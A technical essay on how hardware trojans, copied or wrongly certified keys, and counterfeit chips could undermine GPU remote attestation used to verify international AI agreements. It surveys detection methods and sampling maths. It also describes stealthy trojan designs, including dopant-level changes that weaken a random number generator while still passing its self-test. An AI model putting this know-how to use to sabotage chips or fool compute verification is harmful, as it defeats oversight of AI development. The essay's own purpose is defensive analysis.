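# Hardware trojans and counterfeit chips beneath the attestation root of trust

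## What attestation assumes about the chip

Remote attestation lets a computer chip identify itself, and the software it has loaded, to someone at a distance. The chip signs a statement with a secret key that its maker has certified, and the other party checks the signature before trusting the machine. So far it is mainly used in cloud computing, where a customer wants to know that a rented server is genuine before sending it private data. Researchers on AI governance have proposed a harder use, which is to verify agreements between states to limit how they train or deploy AI. The chips in each state's data centres could give the other states signed evidence of what they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts on-chip features of this kind as one of six possible layers of verification for agreements covering thousands of AI chips, and lists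 untrusted suppliers among that layer's severe security problems.

Suppliers matter because every attestation depends on the root of trust, which is the part of the chip that holds the secret key and that every later check relies on to work correctly. Someone who alters that part during manufacture, or obtains a copy of the key, can produce false attestations that pass verification. Here, the prover is the party whose computing is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it.

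### An attestation, step by step

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an explainer from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes a device that holds a unique key pair, for which its vendor issues a certificate. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which compares them with a policy. The verifier must then grant or withhold something based on the result, because attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads.

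NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators (processors built for AI computation), offers the feature on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*. The Blackwell-generation HGX B300 is a convenient example because NVIDIA has described its attestation publicly, and outside researchers have traced much of the same mechanism on the older Hopper H100.

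NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host computer. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the device as an authentic NVIDIA GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) intercepted traffic between the driver and an H100 and found a chain of five certificates, each signed by the one above it, ending in a self-signed NVIDIA root certificate.

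When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip runs first and accepts only NVIDIA-signed firmware, the lowest level of software. The chip then measures what it has loaded by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. On the H100, the chip combines certain firmware measurements with its fused secret to derive another key pair, the attestation key, which it certifies with the fused device key. Changing that firmware therefore changes the attestation key.

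The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. Without the nonce, a prover could record a good report, change the software, and then replay the old report.

To check the report, the verifier follows the certificate chain up to its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver might supply a false one. It uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It also checks the report's signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. If every check passes, the customer can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts an AI model.

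NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier returns, including whether the nonce matches, whether the certificates and signature are valid, which driver is running, and whether debugging is switched on. All of these checks concern certificates, signatures, software or settings, not the circuit.

Besides making the chip, NVIDIA runs the services that supply reference values, perform remote verification and report revocations, according to its *Architecture Overview*. A customer who runs the verification software locally still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. Even Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier and issues no token if that verifier is unavailable.

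### What a valid signature establishes

Write *sk* for the private attestation key, *pk* for its public counterpart, *n* for the nonce and *h* for the list of measurements. The GPU computes a signature

σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *h*),

where ‖ joins two strings of data, and the verifier computes Verify(*pk*, *n* ‖ *h*, σ). If the signature scheme is sound, a positive result means that someone holding *sk* signed this message, and did so after the verifier chose *n*. The mathematics delivers nothing beyond that. A laptop with a copy of *sk* could sign any list of measurements its owner typed in.

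The verifier must assume two things to conclude from a valid signature that "this GPU has loaded this software". The first is that the circuit matches the design, so that it hashes what it loads and signs only the result. The second is that the key exists only in this chip.

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists six assumptions behind today's secure processors. They include that the factory built the chip as designed, that nobody learned the root secret during manufacture, and that nobody with physical access can extract it cheaply afterwards. Another is that the design itself is secure, which a verifier has to consider separately from manufacture because a chip can match its design exactly and still be compromised if the design contains a backdoor. The verifier therefore needs to have examined the design, which is difficult when, as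 Gu and colleagues complain, NVIDIA leaves the workings of its security engines largely undocumented.

There are three ways for the premises to fail while the signature stays valid.

In the first case, the silicon is altered but the key is genuine. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit that makes it misbehave. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it then does. A payload aimed at attestation might replace the true hash with the approved one, or leak the private key to anyone who knows the trigger. The certificate would be authentic and the signature correct, but *h* would be false.

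A copied key can defeat attestation even when the genuine GPU is sound. The prover loads the key into another device, perhaps an ordinary computer running a simulation, and uses that device to answer the verifier's challenges while the real GPU does undeclared work. On a design like the H100's, the fused device key is more useful to an attacker than the attestation key derived from it, because its holder can certify new attestation keys for whatever firmware the verifier expects. A verifier might notice the same identity in use in two places at once, but not if the prover keeps the original GPU from responding to challenges. Revoking the key helps only after someone learns that it has leaked.

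A dishonest chipmaker can certify a bad chip, or a key that is not in any chip, without slipping a trojan past its own staff or stealing a key.

Counterfeit chips, meaning chips sold as something they are not, only partly overlap with these cases. A fake without a certified key fails attestation, so counterfeits threaten the verifier when they carry a copied or wrongly certified key.

*ZTEE*, a technical essay from the blockchain research group Flashbots, distinguishes trojans from compromised keys, a difference that affects any attempt to inspect a chip. A trojan is by definition physical, so there is at least some hope of finding it by examining the chip. A compromised key may leave no mark, because writing down a chip's key in the factory need not change the chip.

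In NVIDIA's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) observe that a computer that has merely started up has implicitly trusted its hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and they present attestation as the way to confirm it. Attestation can reveal outdated firmware or a wrongly configured board. Using it to rule out misconduct by the vendor or its factory is circular, because the key, the certificate and the reference values all come from the vendor. They also name immutability and formal verification (mathematical proof about a design) as the foundation of the root of trust, but both hold for a given chip only if the factory built it as designed.

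### From design to data centre

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. What an insider can do depends heavily on the stage.

A chip design starts as code that describes how data moves between registers. Software converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer. The design team uses licensed design software and buys ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. It also assembles the chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that the foundry supplies, so the foundry has some influence on the design before manufacturing begins. A malicious engineer or block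 supplier can write a trojan into the design at this stage, and later comparisons between the chip and the layout would not reveal it because the layout would contain it too.

The layout file goes to the foundry, which turns each layer into a mask, a plate used to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer. Staff with access could edit the file before the masks are made, alter a mask, or change a processing step. An altered mask changes every chip made with it, so a saboteur could compromise many chips, but careful examination of any one of them could expose the sabotage in all of them. A saboteur targeting only the chips bound for a particular country would need a separate set of masks and a way to steer the finished chips to the right buyer.

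After fabrication, chips are tested and packaged. In packaging, a contractor cuts up the wafer and mounts each die with its connections. Rekhi and colleagues hold that trojans can enter the chip only before packaging, during design, integration (the combining of in-house and purchased blocks) or manufacturing. They still rate testing as security-critical because a corrupt tester could pass altered chips. A packager could also substitute a different die, but that die would need its own certified key.

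The second premise depends on provisioning, the loading of keys. *RFC 9334* (2023), the reference architecture for attestation from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes two methods. In one, a machine outside the chip generates the key and copies it in. Whoever runs that machine can keep a copy, and even if the factory encrypts the key in transit, it has to exist unencrypted somewhere. The keys that protect the transfer need secure provisioning too, so they raise the same problem. In the other method, the chip generates its own key and the secret part never leaves. This is better, but someone must still get the public part to the certifying authority unaltered. An attacker who can tamper with that step may obtain a valid certificate for a key the attacker chose.

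Generating the key on the chip also assumes that the circuit matches its design. If a trojan makes the chip's random number generator predictable, the saboteur can work out the key even though it never left the chip.

According to Flashbots, Intel's SGX processors use an injected secret, while Apple's Secure Enclave generates its key on the chip and then burns it into fuses. NVIDIA says it fuses the key at manufacture, which is compatible with either method. NVIDIA's documentation for one of its network switches describes separate certifying authorities for its manufacturing facilities, which directly provision and certify device identities. The H100's certificate chain likewise has a "provisioner" certificate directly above the device's own. If NVIDIA certifies its GPUs in a similar way, the power to declare a device genuine is used at the factory site as well as at headquarters.

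Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip between fabrication and delivery. Attestation protects against a courier or reseller who swaps the GPU for a fake, because they have no certified key to put in it. The remaining danger is that somebody opens a genuine chip and reads out its secret key. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protections, and Gu and colleagues explain the exclusion by the difficulty of the work and the high chance of destroying the chip. Those obstacles give some reassurance to a bank renting a server, but less when the attacker is a state that owns thousands of the chips and can accept ruining a few dozen, especially as researchers have already extracted attestation keys from other processors.

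Insiders at different stages can also cooperate, which is the main subject of the NIST paper. Rekhi and colleagues score the threat of trojan insertion from 0 to 10. A conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect.

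These figures are a ranking based on judgement, with no incident data behind them. The paper states that its scale does not measure how much worse one combination is than another. The manufacturer's low rank also depends on the extra circuitry, which some known kinds of trojan don't need. The paper scores only trojans and the theft of designs, so it gives no figure for the theft of attestation keys. The closest example is its case study of chips locked with a secret key to protect their design, which calls provisioning very security-critical because the people who do it hold the keys.

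### When the parties are rivals

In the cloud, the suspected attacker is usually the machine's operator, and the chipmaker is a third party with a reputation to lose. The Trusted Computing Group considers this separation a benefit to customers, because an attack that needs both vendor and operator is less likely. It adds that the separation is less clear now that cloud companies make more of their own chips. It also acknowledges that if a state compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, an opaque hash gives the customer no useful information.

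In an agreement between rival states, the chip maker is no longer a neutral third party, because it has to operate under some state's jurisdiction. If that state is the prover, its government can order the maker to certify doctored chips or to sign certificates for keys held in a simulator. The verifier would learn nothing from the resulting attestations, even though they would pass every check.

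If the chip maker is under the verifier's jurisdiction, the prover has reason to be suspicious instead. The chips in its data centres might carry a trojan to leak its models or shut them down. The prover could also be falsely accused, since a maker that controls the certificates could fabricate a signed report of software that never ran. A prover caught in a real violation could also claim that the report was fabricated, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was. So an attestation that satisfies the verifier may not settle a dispute.

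Having the chip made in a third country does not obviously help. Rekhi and colleagues note that most chip designers now own no factory and rely on foundries abroad, especially for the most advanced processes. NVIDIA, an American company, relies on TSMC of Taiwan. Each border the chip crosses adds people whom one government or the other might pressure or recruit. If several stages fall under a single government, it could order the collusion that the NIST paper treats as the worst case, without any conspiracy among firms. The order would have to reach a fair number of engineers, and some of them might talk. Baker and colleagues base part of their verification scheme on whistleblowers and staff interviews, though they call the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected.

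One response is to monitor production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states register key production facilities, track the chips they make, and place fabrication plants under inspection and continuous monitoring. The proposal is mainly about secret stocks of chips, but inspectors in the plant could in principle watch masks and key provisioning as well, if they had access to process details that foundries guard closely. For accelerators that left the factory before the agreement began, a verifier could examine only the finished chip. The central task would then be to check whether the chip's scanned layout matches the code that describes its design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

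## What theory says about testing finished chips

*High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the US military advisory panel known as the Defense Science Board, concluded that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a tampered chip. It therefore argued for trusted factories on American soil. Simple arithmetic supports much of the panel's pessimism, but it also shows that a verifier would do fairly well in some situations.

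### Why factory tests miss a trigger

Chip factories test what they ship, but the tests are designed to find accidental defects. The standard model of such a defect is the stuck-at fault, in which one wire permanently carries a 0 or a 1. A circuit with *w* wires has 2*w* such faults, so software can find an input that exposes each one. Designers also build in a scan mode, which lets the tester load values directly into the chip's internal memory cells and read them back.

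A trojan is not on the list, and the circuit around it works correctly until the trigger occurs. The tester has to produce the trigger without knowing what it is, and the payload's effect must then reach an output where the tester can see it. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) calculate that a circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers made from up to four wires, and about 100 billion possible trojans. They simulated standard defect tests on eight small benchmark circuits. On average, the tests set off 75% of two-wire triggers but only 20% of four-wire triggers, and they exposed 13% of the four-wire trojans at an output.

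A saboteur can also avoid disturbing the test circuitry. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* describes a 2025 tool that produces sample trojans for research and rejects any insertion that would alter the scan chains or test controls. A verifier may also be unable to use scan mode on the root of trust, because scan mode could expose the secret key.

### How long a random search takes

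If a trojan activates when *n* particular bits take one particular combination of values, a random test activates it with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the tester needs 2ⁿ tests on average. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses this model in its example, where the trigger is one of 2ⁿ input combinations.

At a billion random tests a second, finding a 32-bit trigger takes about 4 seconds on average, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion. A 64-bit trigger takes about 585 years. Trying the combinations in order, without repeats, halves the average to about 292 years. If every chip contains the same trojan, the verifier can split the random search among 10,000 chips and expect a hit in three weeks. But the saboteur can lengthen the trigger to 128 bits by adding some gates, and the same 10,000 chips would then need about 10¹⁸ years.

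These figures overstate how fast a tester can work. Few interfaces on a real chip accept a billion meaningful tests a second, and an attestation request takes far longer than a nanosecond. The prover, however, runs the machine and can send the trigger at any time.

An appendix to the Defense Science Board report reproduces a slide from SEMATECH, a semiconductor industry consortium, that places signal testing "probably in the NP group of problems", alongside the travelling salesman problem. The comparison is a little misleading, because a computer planning a salesman's route has all the data and needs only to search it efficiently, while the design a tester works from does not include the hidden trigger. If the tester can see only the chip's outputs, a better algorithm would not help.

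Triggers can also depend on a sequence of events. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a sequence detector hidden inside a standard cell, so that the netlist still lists the ordinary cell. A sequence helps the saboteur more if the detector resets. A detector that must receive two 32-bit values in immediate succession is as hard to set off as a 64-bit trigger. If it instead stores the first value indefinitely, the tester needs about 4 seconds to find each value. Some triggers, such as accumulated electrical charge, do not correspond to any single digital value.

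### Guided tests

Testers can do better than chance if they can guess how the saboteur works. A saboteur in the foundry who wants a small trojan will probably build its trigger from existing wires that seldom take a certain value. A tester who has the design can find the same wires by simulating the circuit.

Chakraborty and colleagues start with random inputs and rank them by how many wires each one drives to its rare value. They then flip one input bit at a time, keeping any change that raises the count, until every rare wire has taken its rare value at least *N* times. If a trigger uses *q* independent wires whose rare values occur with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_q, the expected number of times it fires during the test is

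*S* = *c* · *N* · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · … · *p*_q,

where *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With *N* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and every probability at 0.2, a two-wire trigger fires 200 times and a four-wire trigger 8 times. An eight-wire trigger fires 0.01 times, which means that the test will almost certainly miss it.

In simulations, guided tests activated 93.5% of four-wire triggers and exposed 83% of the trojans, compared with 89% and 72% for 100,000 random inputs. For two-wire triggers, they achieved coverage similar to random testing with about 85% fewer inputs. But the simulations counted a wire as rare even if it took its less common value one time in five, which makes triggers easier to activate than a stricter cutoff would.

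The methods above all require the chip's design. *COVERT* (2026) addresses processors whose buyers don't have it. It identifies rare internal events in one open-source processor, then has a large language model write programs likely to cause similar events in others. On two other open-source processors, the programs activated over 80% of triggers built from the rarest 5% of events. This is encouraging for small processors of a familiar type, but a tester would have much less information about NVIDIA's security engines, which are largely undocumented.

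### Trojans chosen to evade the tests

Most published success rates come from trojans that researchers placed at random among the rare wires, but a real saboteur would choose the wires deliberately. In *Attrition*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by training a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and reward, to select the wires.

The researchers assume a saboteur in the foundry who has reconstructed the gates from the layout file and knows which type of detection the defender uses, but not the actual test inputs. Before training the agent, they sample large groups of rarely activated wires that a single input can activate together, to stand in for what an unknown test might do. The agent then picks four wires, one at a time. It loses 1,000 points for a combination that no input can activate, since that trojan would be useless, and gains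 500 for a workable trigger that falls outside all the sampled groups.

Gohil and colleagues evaluated 100 trojans on each of eight circuits, the largest with about 193,000 gates. On average, 14% of randomly placed trojans escaped all the input-output tests combined, compared with 64% of the agent's. On mor1kx, an open-source processor, the escape rate was 1% for random trojans and 87% for the agent's. Training took less than 12 hours even on the largest circuits. One of the surviving trojans gave an ordinary program on mor1kx full control of the processor within 12 clock cycles of starting a short sequence of instructions.

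Their headline claim is that the agent's trojans were 47 times as successful against the best input-output test. That figure averages the ratios for individual circuits, and several circuits start from a success rate of 0 or 1%. The plain average success rate rose from 14% to 75%, about fivefold. On one circuit, only 10% of the agent's trojans escaped the combined tests, because that circuit's rare wires tend to activate together. Gohil and colleagues suggest that designers could create this property on purpose.

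The experiment took place entirely in simulation, with four-wire triggers. Wider triggers would have made detection even harder. The result means that a detection rate measured on random trojans is a poor guide to how well a test would catch a saboteur who knows the published test methods. It does not show how often a test would catch a real trojan.

### Measuring the chip

A trojan is made of real transistors, which draw some current even when idle and may slow the wires they connect to. A tester might therefore notice one without ever firing its trigger. Each measurement has four parts:

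reading = design value + chip-to-chip variation + noise + trojan effect.

In symbols, the *j*-th reading of chip *i* is *r*_ij = *d* + *v*_i + *e*_ij + *t*_i. The variation *v*_i exists because transistors differ slightly between batches, between wafers and across a single die. The noise *e*_ij comes from the instrument and its surroundings, and changes with every reading.

If the tester averages *k* readings of one chip, the standard deviation of the noise falls from σ_e to σ_e/√*k*, but the variation between chips stays the same because *v*_i is the same in every reading. Suppose the design value is 100 milliamps, variation and noise each have a standard deviation of 5 milliamps, and the trojan adds 1 milliamp. The total standard deviation is 7.1 milliamps for a single reading, 5.02 for an average of a hundred, and 5.00 for an average of a million, so the trojan's 1 milliamp is still well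 within the ordinary difference between chips.

The tester must also choose a current limit above which to reject a chip. With the noise averaged away and the limit at 110 milliamps, the test rejects 2.3% of clean chips (false positives) and 3.6% of altered chips. The other 96.4% of altered chips pass (false negatives). Lowering the limit catches more trojans but also rejects more clean chips.

Measuring many chips helps if all of them carry the trojan. Across 1,000 chips, independent variation averages down to about 0.16 milliamps, so the trojan's extra 1 milliamp stands out. *Statistical Screening for IC Trojan Detection* (Gwon, Kung and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar procedure. The tester labels each chip positive, negative or inconclusive, then calculates how likely that many positives would be if the design were clean. With a false-positive rate of 10%, five positives among ten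 clean chips would occur only 0.15% of the time. This calculation assumes the chips are independent, but chips from one batch may all draw more current than usual, and averaging within the batch would not remove that shared difference.

Gwon and colleagues also discard test inputs that give unusually scattered readings. In their simulations, this cut false negatives by 60–85%, but the method still missed some trojans of one to three gates in a 100-gate circuit.

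Another way to deal with variation is to compare one part of a chip with another. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, activate the regions of a chip one at a time and compute

*S*_ij = (*I*_i − *I*_j)/*I*_i,

where *I*_i and *I*_j are the currents that two regions draw. If variation raises every current in the chip by 10%, the factor of 1.1 appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. A trojan in only one region changes the ratio. They report finding trojans smaller than 0.01% of a circuit's area, even with large variation, in tests that included a processor of about 100,000 transistors.

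An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so 0.01% of it would be 8 million, far more than a trojan needs. Du and colleagues would divide the chip into more regions, but at 100,000 transistors each there would be 800,000 regions, and the tester would have to activate each one while keeping the others quiet. A tester could compare an accelerator's many copies of the same computing core with one another, but the chip has only one root of trust.

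### The golden reference problem

A tester needs to know what a normal reading looks like to recognise an abnormal one. This knowledge usually comes from a golden reference, such as a chip known to be clean. In 2026, *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* found that most techniques based on electromagnetic emissions still needed golden data or labelled examples.

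A golden chip would be hard to obtain. A trusted foundry could make a few, but *LASCA* (2020) notes that small runs usually cost too much even where such a foundry exists. For a leading-edge accelerator, there may be no other foundry with the same process, and a chip made with a different process would have different currents and delays. A chip from the maker's own stock would not be a reliable reference either, because if the trojan is in the masks, that chip has it too and the comparison would not reveal it.

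Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to get reference readings without a trusted foundry. The tester measures a few chips from a batch, then takes them apart to establish that they are genuine. Their readings become the reference for the rest of the batch. The method depends on an inspection that can recognise a clean chip. The remaining chips also get a weaker check than the dismantled ones, because a trojan can still hide within the variation between chips. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) similarly argues that direct comparison with any golden chip may mislead.

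A design file can replace the golden chip for some purposes. Simulating the design gives the correct output for any input, so a tester checking outputs does not need a golden chip. A tester comparing images can use the layout file, which shows where the wires and transistors should be.

The file is a poor substitute when the test measures current or delay. Simulation gives an estimate of *d*, but the error in that estimate has to be smaller than the trojan's effect, and the estimate depends on how the foundry's transistors turned out. Foundries put small test structures on their wafers to track this. *LASCA* finds that such structures give only a rough calibration and do not accurately characterise individual kinds of gate or metal layer. A suspect foundry also makes the test structures itself and usually supplies the simulation models.

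The file also cannot reveal a trojan that the designers put in it, but formal verification might. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) presents an exhaustive check of a design that covers trigger sequences of any length, which avoids the 585-year problem. The check compares pairs of runs of the same design, so it needs no golden version. It applies to accelerators in which one computation should not affect the next. A root of trust may not fit that description because it has to remember keys and measurements. A proof about the design also does not show that the foundry followed it.

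### Destroying a sample

If no external test is good enough, the verifier can select some chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the layout. Suppose the prover has *N* chips, *K* of them altered, and the verifier destroys *n*. The chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The approximation is easy to understand: when the verifier destroys 300 chips out of 10,000, each altered chip has a 97% chance of escaping.

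Suppose a verifier destructively tests 300 chips chosen at random from a stock of 10,000. If 1% of the stock is altered, the chance that the sample misses all 100 altered chips is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten chips are altered, that chance falls to about 26%. Raising it to 95% would mean destroying about 2,600 chips, more than a quarter of the stock.

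How much this matters depends on what the altered chips can do. If each one only conceals its own work, ten of them hide 0.1% of the prover's computing power, which would hardly matter for most limits on AI training. A prover who wants to hide a tenth of its computing power needs 1,000 altered chips, and a random sample of 30 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. So sampling is better at catching the large violations that a verifier would care about most. It protects the prover less well against sabotage by the chip's maker, because a single altered chip might be enough to leak a valuable model.

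The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector has only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the 95% falls to about 78%. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2009 that validating one chip destructively could take months, which would limit how many chips a verifier could test. A verifier that could test only ten would have about a 10% chance of drawing any of the 100 altered chips.

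They also expected an attacker to alter only a small random sample of the production line, to defeat this sort of inspection. An attacker who alters the masks would need a second mask set to do that. With only one set, the trojan is in all 10,000 chips, and inspecting one is enough if the inspection can detect the change. If it can't, destroying all 10,000 to inspect them would not help. The verifier needs to know how many mask sets the factory used and to examine at least one chip from each.

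### Keeping the sample representative

A sample is evidence only about the chips that were in the pool when it was drawn. Suppose the verifier destroys 300 chips in testing, finds them all clean, and approves the remaining 9,700. If the prover then replaces 100 of those with altered chips, the test could not have caught them, because they were not yet in the pool. The prover can also cheat earlier, by keeping altered chips out of the pool or by learning in advance which chips the verifier will pick.

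*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, sketches a way to detect trojans by destroying and analyzing a sample of chips. The maker registers every chip in a batch before a public source of randomness determines which ones to destroy. After the analysis, a second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers, so that the maker cannot steer altered ones to a colluding operator. The maker could also plant some deliberately altered chips to check whether the inspectors find them.

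The participants did not finish a protocol. One difficulty is that a chip normally proves its identity with its secret key, which stops working once an inspector takes the chip apart. The prover could then deny that the incriminating fragments came from its chip, or an inspector could invent a finding. The suggestions in the notes are to analyse the chips in public, as in some vote recounts, or to add a physical watermark that survives partial destruction.

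After the draw, the verifier needs seals, cameras or inspectors that would reveal any swap of the surviving chips, both before installation and for as long afterwards as the agreement relies on them. It cannot use the attestation key to check for swaps, because a replacement chip may carry a copy of the key.

A physical fingerprint would be more useful, and the variation that hides trojans can supply one. The verifier measures *v*_i for many paths through each chip at registration, then measures them again later. Repeating the readings reduces the noise, and the remaining pattern should differ between chips. The verifier would have to use its own instruments, since an altered chip could report false measurements. It would also have to allow for changes as the chip ages. A match would show that the chip is the one registered, but it could still contain a trojan.

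If the verifier later doubts its seals or fingerprints, it can draw a new sample from the installed chips. Any swapped chips still in place could then be drawn, but each new draw destroys more of the prover's hardware.

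## Trojans designed by changing dopants

Taking a chip apart helps a verifier only if the inspector can recognise an altered one. Inspectors usually compare the wires and the outlines of the transistors with the layout, so a saboteur would want a change that affects neither. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues designed such changes for two security circuits by altering only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts.

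The paper's threat model is a foundry working from the finished layout. A dopant change needs no new gates or wires, so the foundry does not have to fit extra circuitry into the layout. The two trojans in the paper have no trigger, so searching for rare inputs would not help a tester find them. The altered gates misbehave all the time, but in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

### How a dopant change fixes a gate

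An inverter is the simplest logic gate. It turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, using two transistors that act as switches, only one of which is closed at a time. A p-MOS transistor connects the output to the supply voltage (1) when the input is 0, and an n-MOS transistor connects the output to ground (0) when the input is 1.

Each transistor has two terminals, the source and the drain, set in a larger region of silicon called a well. Dopants make silicon either n-type or p-type, and a boundary between the two types lets current through in only one direction. A p-MOS transistor has p-type terminals in an n-type well. The well connects permanently to the supply voltage, but the boundary normally keeps that voltage from reaching the output.

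If the factory gives the p-MOS terminals n-type dopant instead, they become the same type as the well. The boundary between them disappears, and the output has a permanent path to the supply. The n-MOS transistor could still pull the output towards ground when the input is 1, so the saboteur also changes the dopant at that transistor's source, which cuts it off from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input.

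The metal wires, the polysilicon (which forms the transistors' control electrodes), the wells and the outlines of the transistors keep their original shapes, so an inspector who compares images of those layers with the layout will find no difference. A saboteur can also dope only part of a transistor's area, so that it still works but can carry less current. Becker and colleagues consider such changes practical because a company already sells a very similar technique for hiding circuits from reverse engineers.

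### The weakened random number generator

They modelled their first target on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors because Intel had published a good deal about how the generator works and how the chip tests it.

The generator starts with an entropy source, a pair of inverters connected in a loop that settles unpredictably into one of two states. A health test checks that the resulting bits vary enough, and a conditioner condenses them into seeds. A unit called the rate matcher then uses the AES cipher to turn each seed into one or more 128-bit random numbers.

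The rate matcher stores two secret 128-bit values, *K* and *c*. To produce a random number, it adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with *K* as the key:

output = AES_*K*(*c*).

It then encrypts two more values of *c* and uses the results to update *K* and *c*. The rate matcher also mixes in a new seed whenever one is ready. This happens after every output under light load, and must happen at least once every 512 outputs.

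The trojan alters the flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) that hold *K* and *c*, so that all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* become constants chosen by the saboteur. Each altered flip-flop needs dopant changes in only four of its 32 transistors. With *n* = 32, the saboteur alters 224 flip-flops, or 896 transistors.

The output still has 128 bits, but it now depends on only *n* unknown bits. Someone who knows the constants can guess the output with probability 1/2ⁿ instead of 1/2¹²⁸. For *n* = 32 there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, which a computer can try in a few seconds.

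### Why the tests still pass

The generator tests itself each time the chip powers up. It disconnects the entropy source, feeds in a fixed sequence of bits, and reduces the last four outputs to a 32-bit checksum, which it compares with a stored value. The saboteur knows the sequence, so they can simulate the altered generator with different constants until one set produces the correct checksum. Becker and colleagues estimate that this takes 2³¹ tries on average. The average for independent guesses is 2³², but either search is short.

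The self-test then reconnects the entropy source and checks it, and the source passes because the trojan doesn't alter it. The saboteur could instead have disabled the self-test's error signal, but a test that never rejected a defective chip would look suspicious. With matched constants, the self-test still catches ordinary defects. Intel left out scan chains for security reasons, so the factory has no other way to test the generator.

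Standard randomness tests check for statistical patterns, such as too many 1s. AES removes such patterns even when its inputs differ in only a few bits. Becker and colleagues ran NIST's randomness test suite on the altered generator's output with *n* = 32, and the output passed every test.

A tester who suspected this trojan could look for repeated outputs instead. With only 2³² possible values, the chance of a repeat passes one half after about 77,000 outputs, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a sound generator. The saboteur can make repeats rarer by choosing a larger *n*, but that also makes the output harder to guess. With *n* = 64, the tester would need about 5 billion outputs, and the saboteur would have to search 2⁶⁴ possibilities. However, a root of trust may never reveal the raw random numbers the tester needs.

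*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes another defence, which is to keep the self-test's inputs secret until the factory has finished the chip. In one version, the buyer then programs the chip with a key that determines the test inputs. In the other, a remote server sends new inputs each time and checks the resulting checksum. The saboteur can no longer choose the constants to match a known checksum, so the altered generator has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing each test.

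The remote version would suit a verifier, which could send test inputs much as it sends nonces. A saboteur might try to alter the self-test circuit too, but the altered circuit would need a working copy of the generator to answer unknown tests correctly, and that copy would add gates that an inspector could see.

### A cipher circuit that leaks its key

The paper's other trojan leaves every output correct and leaks a secret through power consumption. A chip's power use depends slightly on the values it is processing, so an attacker with measuring equipment can sometimes work out a key. Becker and colleagues targeted the S-box, a component of AES, built in a logic style meant to prevent this. In this style, each signal travels alongside its opposite, so the number of 1s stays constant. All signals return to 0 between steps, and a random mask bit decides which wire of each pair carries the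 true value.

The trojan changes two small gates inside a single AND circuit. When the circuit's first input is 1 and its second is 0, and only then, the paths to the supply and to ground now conduct at the same time, whatever the mask bit. Extra current flows, but the output still reads correctly as 0 because the saboteur weakens the path to the supply. In simulations shown in Becker and colleagues' conference slides, the energy used in that case rose from about 68 to about 121 femtojoules. For every other input it fell slightly.

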